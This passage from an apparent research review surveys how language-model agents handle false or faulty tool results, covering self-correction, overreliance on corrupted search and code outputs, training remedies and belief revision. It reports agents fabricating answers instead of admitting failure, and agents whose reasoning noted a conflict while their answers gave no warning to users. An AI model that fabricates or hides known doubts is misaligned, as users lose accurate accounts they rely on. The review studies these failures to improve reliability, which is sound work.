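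Another test added an inspector, an extra agent that reviews the pipeline's work. An inspector that could see the original problem raised accuracy under the fault to 81.7% with Qwen3-14B, 77.5% with Qwen3-8B, 78.3% with Phi-4 and 41.7% with Llama. A blind inspector, which could not see the problem, did not help. With the two Qwen models, it turned no wrong answers into right ones or right answers into wrong ones. Across the four models, accuracy was 35.8 to 60.8 points higher with the inspector that saw the problem than with the blind one. When there was no fault, the blind inspector lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 19.2 points and Llama's by 13.3.

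The blind inspector, an additional reviewer who sees only the corrupted message, comes close to a direct test of the indistinguishability argument. A corrupted message that is consistent with itself looks much like a correct message about a different problem, and the inspector cannot tell which it is. Giving later agents the full transcript did not make up for the missing problem either, because the transcript started with the corrupted message. When all three later agents could already see the problem, adding the transcript made no detectable difference for three models and lowered Llama's score by 7.5 points.

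Some of the gain from showing the problem may come from repairing a badly designed pipeline rather than recovering from the fault. For Qwen3-14B, showing the problem raised accuracy by 39.2 points with the fault and 30.0 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama's gains were also too similar to separate, and the fault did not detectably lower its accuracy. For Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, the gain was clearly larger with the fault. Bu and colleagues also built a three-stage pipeline, where the gain was clearly larger with the fault for all four models. For three of the four models, a single call with no pipeline was more accurate than the fault-free four-stage pipeline, so splitting these problems into stages was a poor design to begin with.

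Seeing the original problem again was also not always enough for a model to recover. With the problem in view and the fault still present, Phi-4 answered 58.3% of the problems correctly. When Bu and colleagues replaced the corrupted message with an uninformative line, it answered 79.2% correctly, so the false answer had continued to mislead it even though it could have recomputed the result. The Qwen models were not misled in this way. On tasks that involved following moves on a grid, Phi-4 got every answer right without a fault. With a fault, it got only 5.8% right and Qwen3-14B got 22.5%, even though all later agents had seen the task.

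Bu and colleagues ran all four models with extended reasoning switched off, and they chose their statistical tests after seeing the average results. Their main evidence also comes from one type of fault in arithmetic problems whose text contains everything needed for the answer. Showing the catalogue agent the user's question again, by contrast, would not help, because the question does not contain the count. For most tool calls, the equivalent of the arithmetic problem's text is an independent source of the same fact.

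### Self-correction without feedback

Research on whether models can correct themselves started with errors in their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined intrinsic self-correction as revising an answer without outside feedback. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but Huang and colleagues noticed that those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the models only revised wrong answers.

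With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 41.8%, largely because asking it to review its answer led it to switch to another plausible option.

A better reasoner could find an error in its answer to a school mathematics problem without new information, because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. The inequality does not forbid this. People sometimes cite these results as proof that a model cannot correct itself without new information, but the results show only that the models of 2023 were poor at judging their own work, and later research has reached different results.

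In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model begin a solution, used another model to insert an error (for example, changing 1.5 to 15), and let the first model continue as if it had written the text itself. The first model could still see the original question. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 89.3% of the problems, compared with 96.4% without the inserted error. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. All the models had the same evidence, so the differences reflect how well each one used it.

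Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, repeated the test of intrinsic self-correction with 29 open-weight models and found both large gains and large losses. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 comparisons on reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang explains much of the variation with a simple identity:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h

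Revision changes accuracy by (1 − A)r − Ah, where A is the accuracy before revision, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h is the share of correct answers that it spoils. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on GSM8K, repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its correct ones, for a net gain of 25.5 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 90% would lose almost 14 points. An automatic second look is therefore worthwhile for a good model only if it spoils very few correct answers. A 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 met this condition, starting at about 80%, spoiling only 4.2% of its correct answers and gaining 6.5 points. Llama's starting score is unusually low for that model, which suggests that its first answers left little room for reasoning and that some of its gain came from working through the problems properly for the first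 time during revision.

These experiments concern errors in the model's own work. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi tested whether a second look also helps when a tool has supplied the error. They corrupted at most one tool result in each of 31 mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 72.4% of the affected problems correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 81.5%, although both had answered every problem correctly without the corruption. When the harness required the models to reconsider their reasoning and tool use before submitting an answer, both returned to 100%. When no results were corrupted, each model wrongly flagged a correct result in one of the 31 problems, but this did not reduce its accuracy.

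In most runs, the models called a tool again as well as reflecting. Of the 55 affected runs in which they had to reconsider, 39 included a different tool call after the corrupted result and 11 repeated the same call. Because the corruption happened only once, the repeated calls returned the true value. The other five runs included no further call, and all five ended with the right answer. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also acknowledge that the problems were easy enough to work out without a tool. The experiment shows that requiring a second look can prompt capable models to recover an answer they can recompute or request again. It gives no reason to expect the same when the only source of a fact has a persistent fault.

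### When the model is faulty and the tools are sound

The limits of reasoning matter less when the error comes from the model, because the environment can then supply the correction. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme version of this case, in which computer memory errors can alter a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The study simulated such errors by flipping two bits of one randomly chosen weight for the whole run, while the tools and harness kept working correctly. It compared more than 4,300 runs with such a fault to more than 2,400 without one.

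Of the three benchmarks, only AgentDojo let agents take several turns and so gave them a chance to recover. When a faulty model wrote a malformed tool call, the agent still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of runs, depending on the model. In some cases the agent saw that the change it wanted had not happened and issued a corrected call. In others it compared its call with the tool's specification and found the mismatch. Both repairs depended on reliable information from outside the damaged model, either a new observation or a correct specification.

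When a fault instead made the model repeat a single token until it reached its output limit, no agent recovered. This output contained no action, so the environment returned nothing that could have corrected it, and the harness ended the run.

Rubey and colleagues' figures give little support for their claim that recovery makes runs more expensive. Faults raised output tokens by 38.0% across all benchmarks, but runs with endlessly repeated tokens accounted for 96% of the increase. On AgentDojo, output grew by only 5.6% and the number of turns fell. The recovery rates for Qwen3.8-27B are also hard to interpret, because its malformed calls were so common (61.4%) that many probably had nothing to do with the injected faults.

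A few faults produced fluent text and valid tool calls with the wrong content, such as a misread number or an unjustified change to a transaction. Even working tools rarely catch these errors, because a well-formed request with the wrong amount does not trigger an error message.

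## How much agents trust their tools, and whether that can be changed

When a tool's result conflicts with the model's own answer, the agent has to choose between them. It will repeat the tool's mistakes if it always follows the tool, but it gains nothing from having tools if it always keeps its own answer. How much the agent should trust a tool depends on how often the tool is right compared with the model.

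### When the tool is the better bet

Suppose a tool gives the right answer with probability t, and the model, working alone, with probability p. Assume that their mistakes are independent and that two wrong answers never coincide. The two then disagree unless both are right, so the probability of a disagreement is 1 − tp. The tool is right and the model wrong with probability t(1 − p), which gives

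P(tool right | disagreement) = t(1 − p) / (1 − tp)

The same reasoning gives p(1 − t) / (1 − tp) for the model, so the tool is more likely to be right exactly when t is greater than p.

If a model that is right 90% of the time answers 1,000 questions with a tool that is right 99% of the time, the two disagree on 109 questions. The tool is right on 99 of these (91%), the model on 9, and neither on 1. If the tool is right only 80% of the time, they disagree on 280 questions, and the tool is right on 80 of them (29%) and the model on 180. An agent that always follows this weaker tool gets 80% of its answers right instead of 90%. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found in experiments that persistently misleading tools can leave an agent worse off than having no tool feedback.

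In practice, t and p vary from question to question. A model's confidence may be near total for a capital city and near zero for yesterday's share prices. The chance that a result is right also depends on its content. A search result that gives "11" as the chancellor of Germany is almost certainly wrong, however reliable the search engine usually is. An agent is well calibrated if its trust in each result matches the chance that the result is right.

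An agent that follows a false result has therefore not always made a bad judgment. Even with the 99% tool, an agent that sensibly defers in every disagreement will be wrong in 10 of the 109 cases. Experiments that feed agents false results count all such cases as errors, so their figures are more informative when the agent had some way to tell that the result was false.

### False results from three kinds of tool

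Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how much 14 models trust three tools: web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that does part of the task) and a code executor (which runs programs the model writes). Each time, they took a correct tool result and changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

For web search, Yang and colleagues used 418 factual questions and had another model rewrite the search results to support a false answer. In the plausible version, the false answer was a real value that was once correct or is easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former chancellor. In another version it was the answer to an unrelated question, and in a third it was an invented name or an absurd number. The sub-agent summarized papers and novels, and its summaries contained one false claim, which either replaced a central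 claim or was added to the true ones. The code executor evaluated 300 arithmetic expressions. Yang and colleagues scaled every number it printed up or down, by a factor of between 1.01 and 2 in the milder version and between about 2 and 101 in the stronger one. They also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent carries the false content into its final answer. A high rate is unsurprising on questions the model could not have answered without the tool, so Yang and colleagues also report an override rate. This is the adoption rate on questions the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives percentages averaged over the 14 models for the plausible version of each false result (the replaced claim and the milder scaling for the last two tools).

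| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7 | 28.8 | 85.3 |
| Adoption rate | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
| Override rate | 56.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |

Deferring to web search was usually the better choice, which makes its adoption rate less alarming. Without a tool, the models answered barely half of the questions correctly, whereas six of them answered 94.2% correctly when the search results were sound. Many of the answers also change over time, which is a good reason to prefer a search result to an old memorized answer. But the override rate stayed above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models correctly answered without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered search results.

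Agents also adopted 12.6% of the unrelated answers, many of which were not the kind of thing the question asked for. They adopted invented answers almost three times as often (36.9%). A made-up name looks like a plausible answer, and a model cannot easily rule out that someone it has never heard of holds an office.

With the code executor, the models differed widely in how often they adopted a false number. OpenAI's four models solved 85% to 94% of the problems on their own, but adopted the false number on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 7.1%, and Muse Glimmer on 4.7%. Agents adopted about half of the false results that had the right sign, and fewer of those with the wrong sign. A working code executor hardly ever makes an arithmetic mistake, so a model that is right nine times in ten should normally defer to it. In this experiment, however, every number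 the executor printed was wrong, so an agent with doubts could have exposed the fault by having it compute 2 + 2.

The 14 models did not include the largest ones, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on a subset of the questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted about half of the plausible false answers. Their override rates, between 33.3% and 40.0%, were better than the main group's average but similar to or worse than those of its best models.

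Agents were not consistently more careful on harder tasks. The override rate reached 91.9% when a sub-agent reported on a long document, but was 21.4% in mathematical word problems with a code executor. On tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, the accuracy of six models fell from over 98% when the tools returned correct results to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false ones.

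Trust also depended on how the information arrived. Agents adopted 40.2% of the false numbers that came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output and 3.8% when it appeared as background text. For search results, adoption was similar whether they came from the tool (75.4%) or the user (77.4%). Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions also differed in which tools the agent could use and how the conversation ran. Still, the results suggest that tests that paste false passages into a prompt may not predict how an agent will behave.

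### Doubt that does not reach the answer

When agents passed on false content from the search engine or the code executor, they warned the user in only 4.2% of answers. Without Muse Glimmer, which warned far more often than any other model, the rate was 1.5%. Yet the agents often behaved as if something was wrong. They tended to make more tool calls when the results were false than when they were correct, and this was true of nearly every model with the code executor.

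Some models reason more explicitly. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which the agent had adopted the false value. With the code executor, the two Qwen models that reason at length before answering mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs. Their reasoning contained the correct value in 73% and 64% of the runs, but the final answer still gave the false one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the reasoning summaries available for its search runs, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user.

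Writing down the correct value does not show that these models knew it was correct when they reported a different one. A model whose own result differs from the code executor's must choose between them, and a normal code executor is more likely to be right. The percentages also cover only runs that ended in a wrong answer. The larger Qwen model adopted the false number in just 19.2% of all its code executor runs, and the figures do not include how often its doubts led it to the right answer in the rest.

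The failure to warn the user is harder to excuse. When two values conflict, at least one must be wrong, and the agent could easily tell the user so, whichever value it uses.

Models' internal activations also suggest that they often have the information needed to spot a false result but don't use it. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to distinguish false from correct executor results in three open-weight models. The probes scored between 0.993 and 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Reversed signs probably made the results easier to tell apart, but the models clearly represented a difference that their answers often did not reflect.

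### Reasoning usually makes agents more careful

Reasoning can reduce how often a model accepts errors from its tools without preventing all of them. Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3 with and without extended thinking. Thinking lowered the adoption of plausible false results from all three tools: web search, a code executor and a sub-agent. For example, adoption fell from 81.9% to 63.1% for the smaller model with web search, and from 37.9% to 19.2% for the larger model with the code executor. The override rate also fell for search and code, but rose slightly for both sizes with the sub-agent.

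Kaynar and colleagues tested the effect of removing reasoning by rerunning their fault experiments with four agents that acted directly, without writing down any reasoning first. Fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and the rate went up for every model and every type of fault. With truncated data, it rose from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers stayed almost the same (45.6% with reasoning and 45.5% without).

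The additional fabrications therefore almost entirely replaced honest failures, which fell from 37% to about 29%. Reasoning helped these agents recognize that a result was incomplete and admit failure instead of inventing an answer, but it did not help them get the missing data more often.

### Correct results that models reject

Agents can also make mistakes by trusting their tools too little. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to solve mathematics problems using Python code. In one problem, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached through its own reasoning.

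Xu and colleagues used a language model to search more than 32,000 solutions for conflicts between the model's reasoning and the tool's result. Such conflicts appeared in 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. For each of the four models and four datasets they examined further, at least 15% of the errors were cases in which the model ignored a correct tool result.

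This seems to contradict the results of Yang and colleagues, where models gave up correct answers in favour of a broken executor's output. Part of the explanation is that a model's program for a difficult problem may be wrong. Its result can then be wrong even when the executor works correctly, so the model has some reason to doubt it. Such a mistake is much less likely in a single arithmetic expression. Xu and colleagues also report the 15% as a share of wrong answers, so it is weak evidence of how often the models reject a correct result across all problems.

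Their remedy uses the model's confidence in its own code. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. For a program of n tokens, the method takes the highest probability m at each position and computes the geometric mean:

C = (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)^(1/n)

If C reaches a fixed threshold, the system inserts an instruction for the model to accept the result and answer. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to reconsider the reasoning and code. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points for the eight models tested. For some models, much of this gain came from a single benchmark. SimpleTIR-7B rose from 30.1% to 46.7% on that benchmark, but by only one to three points on each of the others.

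The method works in this setting because the code is the component in doubt. It would not protect an agent from the faulty executor in Yang and colleagues' experiments. If the model were fully confident in a correct program, the system would instruct it to accept whatever false number the executor returned.

### Trust and model strength

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found that stronger models deferred more to their tools. Their agents had to assign scientific papers to one of 40 subject areas and could consult a graph neural network, which classifies items using the links between them (here, citations). Averaged over all groups of papers, the agent's answer matched the network's 60% of the time when the agent used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 97% with a 3-billion one and 98% with a 7-billion one.

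Wang and Vemuri describe the larger models as parrots that bypass their own reasoning. They divided the papers into three groups by how many of a paper's neighbours in the citation network share its subject. Without any graph tool, the 7-billion-parameter model classified 16%, 20% and 42% of the papers in these groups correctly, compared with 30%, 44% and 71% for the tool. Because the tool was more accurate in every group, a model that could not tell the tool's good results from its bad ones was right to defer to it.

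The model would have done better if it had made exceptions in the right cases. A perfect chooser, which picks the correct answer whenever any of the tested methods produced it, would have beaten the agent by 12 to 22 points. Some of that gain relied on a separate agent that looked up the subjects of neighbouring papers. By Wang and Vemuri's description, the agent with the neural network did not have that lookup, so that part of the gain was not available to it.

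The agent rarely looked at the network's anomaly score, which was meant to flag the network's likely mistakes, and this is better evidence of poor judgment. In 83% of queries, the 7-billion-parameter model made one call, read the predicted label and stopped, although it could have made six calls. The instructions required it to consult its tools before answering, but did not require it to stop after one call.

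Wang and Vemuri then tried to decide from outside when to use the neighbour lookup instead of the network. A simple rule raised accuracy from 71% to 83% where neighbours mostly shared a subject, but lowered it elsewhere and made the overall result slightly worse. Their best method, which used four standard signs of uncertainty, recovered at most about a third of the possible gain. An agent may therefore lack the information it needs to judge how much to trust its tools. If so, urging it to be more sceptical will not help much.

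The trend with size also rests on three small models from one family, and the smallest departed from the network partly through lack of skill, since doing so made it less accurate. In the larger study by Yang and colleagues, bigger models generally adopted fewer false results, though not with every tool. Between the 12-billion and 31-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, the adoption rate fell from 61.4% to 22.5% with the sub-agent but barely changed with the code executor.

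### When a tool's reliability changes

Trust that was justified at the start of a session can become outdated. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people must notice that a card-sorting rule has changed. The agent handles 90 turns of scheduling requests with three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which works at a time. At three points the working group may change without notice. Calls to the other groups return a bare failure message, so the agent can see that a call has failed and must change its habit of using that group.

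When the working group changed to one that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did not call the working group at all in 57% of turns and completed only 39%. GPT-5.5 completed 87%, mainly because it kept calling several groups at once. This is a reasonable precaution when reliability is uncertain, although it requires extra calls.

Ye's main score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so it penalizes this precaution. An instruction to reuse the tool that worked last and switch after a failure raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. It hardly helped MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32). GPT-5.5 mostly became more efficient, since it had already been completing most of the work. The instruction also stopped DeepSeek from leaving out the working group after a switch to an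 unfamiliar one.

### Prompts and reliability labels

Ye's instruction could be precise because every failure was visible. A precise instruction is harder to write for false results that look normal. Yang and colleagues tried adding three instructions to the prompt: to check results against the model's own knowledge and the task ("compare"), to investigate conflicts with further tool calls ("verify"), and to report conflicts to the user ("disclose"). The table gives percentages averaged over six models. Accuracy refers to runs with correct tool results, and adoption to runs with plausible false ones.

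| Tool and measure | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

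All three instructions reduced adoption, but none came close to eliminating it. "Compare" had the largest effect with search, lowering adoption by 7.8 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and every avoided adoption becomes a correct answer, the instruction helps overall only when more than about 30% of search results are false. It would therefore be harmful for most uses of a search engine.

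"Verify" had almost no such drawback, and the experiment probably understates its value. Every search for a given question returned results rewritten to support the same false answer, so an agent that searched again found more support for it. Requiring a second look worked far better in Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's experiment, where models returned to 100% accuracy, because the fault occurred only once and the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool.

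A tool's provider could also state how reliable a result is. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told six models to take them into account. Agents adopted 70.3% of the results labelled low and 74.9% of those labelled high. Even with a reliability score of 0.10 out of 1, adoption was 71.5%. Naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source made little difference. Every model adopted fewer results with the low label than with the high one, but a well-calibrated agent would have responded much more strongly. The provider would also need to know which results deserve the low label, and it usually doesn't when a service has a silent fault.

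Prompts also have a limited effect on how much models trust visual tools. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) showed a model pictures of objects in plain view, together with a false report that a detector had not found them. The model's average probability of saying that the object was visible was 0.142 with the false report, compared with 0.993 with a correct one. An instruction to distrust reports that contradict the image raised the probability with the false report only to 0.461. The instruction barely lowered the probability when the report was correct (0.991).

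Liu and colleagues conclude that it may be better to keep a doubtful result out of the model's context altogether. They recorded the model's preferred answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls, and found that 11.8% of the calls changed it from wrong to right and 9.9% from right to wrong. Their system is a small classifier that decides whether to carry out each call the agent requests. It reduced the number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher. Because the classifier decides before the result exists, it can only avoid calls that seem unnecessary. It cannot recognize a false result, so the harness has to check for those after the call.

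### Training on faulty tools

If instructions have only a limited effect, one might train the model itself. The results seem to conflict, because some researchers report almost no improvement and others report very large improvements.

Yang and colleagues tried several standard training methods on three open-weight models. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate successful runs, including some in which the agent resisted a false search result. This lowered the adoption rate of Qwen3-30B from 83.1% to 78.6%, but raised that of GPT-OSS-20B from 68.8% to 78.6% and made all three models less accurate when search results were correct. Direct preference optimization trained the models to prefer one response in a pair, here the one that resisted the false result. It lowered adoption for every model, by between 1.1 and 4.7 percentage points. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct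 answers after both true and false results, helped only Qwen3-30B.

The study also tested activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it writes. The vector was the average difference between the states that followed false executor results and those that followed correct ones. Mild steering made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer false numbers and answer more questions correctly. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B also adopted fewer false numbers, but their accuracy did not improve as much, so these models often gave up the false answer without finding the true one. The strongest steering reduced accuracy even when the executor worked.

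*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than 50,000 runs that contained a fault and a suitable response to it, such as repeating the call, correcting its format, switching tools or stopping. When an error occurs, the system also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures. Gemma-3-12B recovered from 89.68% of faults with this system, compared with 23.75% before training and 32.76% after training on successful runs only. Without the lookup the rate was 61.4%, so both the training and the lookup helped. GPT-5 wrote the recovery examples, simulated the tools and graded the results against guidelines that listed the expected responses. The scores may therefore partly reflect how well the models learned GPT-5's way of recovering.

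In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models in simulated environments with unclear users and faulty tools. The tools could fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant replies. Training began without these disturbances and added more whenever the model succeeded almost as often with them as without them. On the retail tasks of AgentNoiseBench, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 24.1% to 36.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same basic algorithm raised it to 31.8%, so training with disturbances accounts for 4.6 points of the gain. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding difference was 5.5 points.

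Another experiment tested training and context separately and together. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model customer-service tasks in which each tool call had up to a 40% chance of a fault. They trained it with reinforcement learning on cases where the agent had to retry, switch to another tool or accept that the task was impossible. They also added notes to its context with alternative tools, rules for recovery and estimates of how often recovery from each kind of error succeeds. On 402 tasks held out from training, success rose from 20.1% to 26.4% with training alone, 36.9% with the notes alone and 40.8% with both.

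The benefits depended on the type of fault. The table gives the success rate in percent for some of the nine types.

| Fault | Original model | With notes | With notes and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Login error | 13.5 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| Partial data | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Outdated value | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| Factual error | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

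The notes helped most with announced faults, where the agent can match an error message to the advice. Outdated values and factual errors give it no message to match. The notes raised success by less than 3 points for outdated values and lowered it by 4.6 points for factual errors. Adding training to the notes raised success on factual errors by 10.5 points, to 6.0 points above the original model. These are single estimates from one training run, and the researchers treat the differences between fault types as descriptive.

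This pattern explains much of the apparent conflict. Vuddanti and colleagues mostly trained models to respond to visible errors, and the skill of choosing whether to retry, switch or stop transfers from one tool to another. The false search results in the experiments of Yang and colleagues had no visible sign of error, so a model could resist them only if it knew the particular fact or found the result suspicious. Learning to resist one false answer does not give a model the knowledge it needs to reject a false answer about a different fact.

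The environments also differed in whether an agent could still get the correct answer from its tools. In *Bench2Robust*, random faults affected the same tool at most twice in a row, so an agent that had learned to check again could often obtain the correct value. Yang and colleagues removed the correct answer from every search result, so an agent trained to be suspicious could fall back on its memory or decline to answer, but could not find the answer by searching again.

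## How a false belief survives through a run

An agent that has accepted a false result usually keeps working with it. Liu and colleagues found that a wrong output from a visual tool overturned a model's correct judgment in 43 of 309 cases. In a single-question task this leads to one wrong answer, but in a longer task the agent can build a plan on the false result and follow it for many steps.

A false belief persists when the agent accepts an incorrect observation, bases its plan on it, and keeps using it after the source is no longer in its context. Suppose a scientist wants to run a study with 100 human lung samples and asks an agent to plan it. The agent queries the tissue catalogue, which ignores the organ filter and returns 120 samples instead of the 30 that are from lungs. The agent concludes that the institute has enough samples, decides not to ask a partner institute for more, and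 draws up a budget without shipping costs. Forty steps later, the history has grown too long, and the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The summary includes the line "120 lung samples available" but not the query that produced the number, so the agent can no longer see that the number depended on a filter.

Wang and colleagues, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that a summary can silently change "not checked" to "verified". They recommend storing each fact with its source, the time it was observed and any uncertainty about it. A stored claim's provenance is the record of which observation it came from.

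The belief may also survive contrary evidence. If the agent later lists the lung samples and receives 30 records, it may assume that these are the first page of a longer list.

### Withdrawing a belief and what rests on it

After the catalogue's reply, the agent in the example holds four beliefs:

1. The institute has 120 human lung samples.
2. The study will use 100 of them and leave 20.
3. The study needs no samples from the partner institute.
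4. The budget needs no money for shipping.

Only line 1 comes directly from the false observation. The agent derived each later line from the one before it. If the agent learns that the true count is 30 and corrects only line 1, the budget will still be wrong. The agent may even reason backwards from line 2, adding the 100 samples used to the 20 left over to get 120.

Researchers in classical AI and logic studied this problem decades ago. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published the best-known theory of belief revision in 1985. It sets conditions for changing a set of beliefs rationally. Someone who gives up a belief must also give up enough others that the rest no longer imply it, but no more than necessary. The agent must therefore give up line 2. Lines 3 and 4 do not imply that there are 120 samples, so the theory would allow the agent to keep them.

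Truth maintenance systems, which date from the 1970s, are stricter. These programs store the justification for each belief. When a belief loses its last justification, the program withdraws it and checks every belief that depended on it. Withdrawing line 1 would also remove the other three. If the partner institute shipped samples for free, line 4 would have its own justification and would stay.

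A language model's history is text, with no record of which statements depend on which others. Correcting one line leaves the rest unchanged, so the model has to infer which later statements depended on the corrected one.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, tested how well models decide which earlier results to keep when a user changes their mind. A false observation raises the same problem. In one example, an agent has searched for hotels and filtered them by area and then by rating. The user then asks for a hotel near the airport instead. The rating condition hasn't changed, but the agent applied it to hotels in the wrong area, so the resulting list is useless. A model that judges each step separately tends to keep the list. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on a step's own condition can always avoid invalid results and still reuse all the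 valid ones, because the condition is the same whether or not the step's input is still valid.

On 188 artificial plans, GPT-4o judged each earlier result separately and achieved 28% of the possible savings, but it reused 30 results that were no longer valid. When it was also told whether each step's direct inputs were still valid, it achieved 52% and reused two invalid results. In a third version, the model only identified what had changed, and ordinary code traced the consequences. This version achieved all of the possible savings and reused no invalid results, and two other models did equally well with it. The method needs a complete record of what each step used, which a typical agent's history does not contain.

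A further test suggests that leftover text can itself hurt an agent's performance. In 120 runs with GPT-5, an agent that kept its work and its full message history after a change succeeded 11% of the time, no better than one that started over. When Chowdhury kept the work but replaced the history with a short statement of what was done and what remained, the success rate rose to 52%. The shorter text may also have helped because models often use long contexts poorly.

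### One bad observation or a bad source

Whether a false belief lasts depends heavily on what the agent sees next. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues) varied only what an agent's search tool returned, keeping the agent's instructions, tools and eight-step limit the same. The tool returned faithful evidence, paragraphs from the wrong pages, or no evidence, in which case the model had to rely on its memory.

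The agents answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and judged claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. The HotpotQA scores are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The FEVER scores are percentages of correct judgments.

| Task | Model | Faithful evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
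|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

Every model did worse with misleading evidence than with none. GPT-4o knew many of the answers, so its score could fall the most. A weak search tool does not explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a nearly ideal search tool, its score rose to 54.9 with faithful evidence but stayed at 4.8 with misleading evidence. The score was 9.5 with wrong pages on a related topic, which look more like an ordinary search mistake.

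Some of the collapse probably has little to do with false beliefs. A FEVER answer is one of a few labels, so 3.1% is far below chance, which suggests that many runs ended without a usable answer. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps when the evidence was misleading. A misleading source can keep an agent searching until it runs out of steps, even if the agent doesn't believe anything the source returns.

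In another condition, only the first search was misleading and later ones returned faithful evidence. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 39.1, well above its score with no evidence and not far below the 44.8 it scored with only faithful evidence. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the agent's first step. It worked fairly well when the source stayed the same throughout (0.796 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but it was close to chance (0.516) when the source became reliable after the first search.

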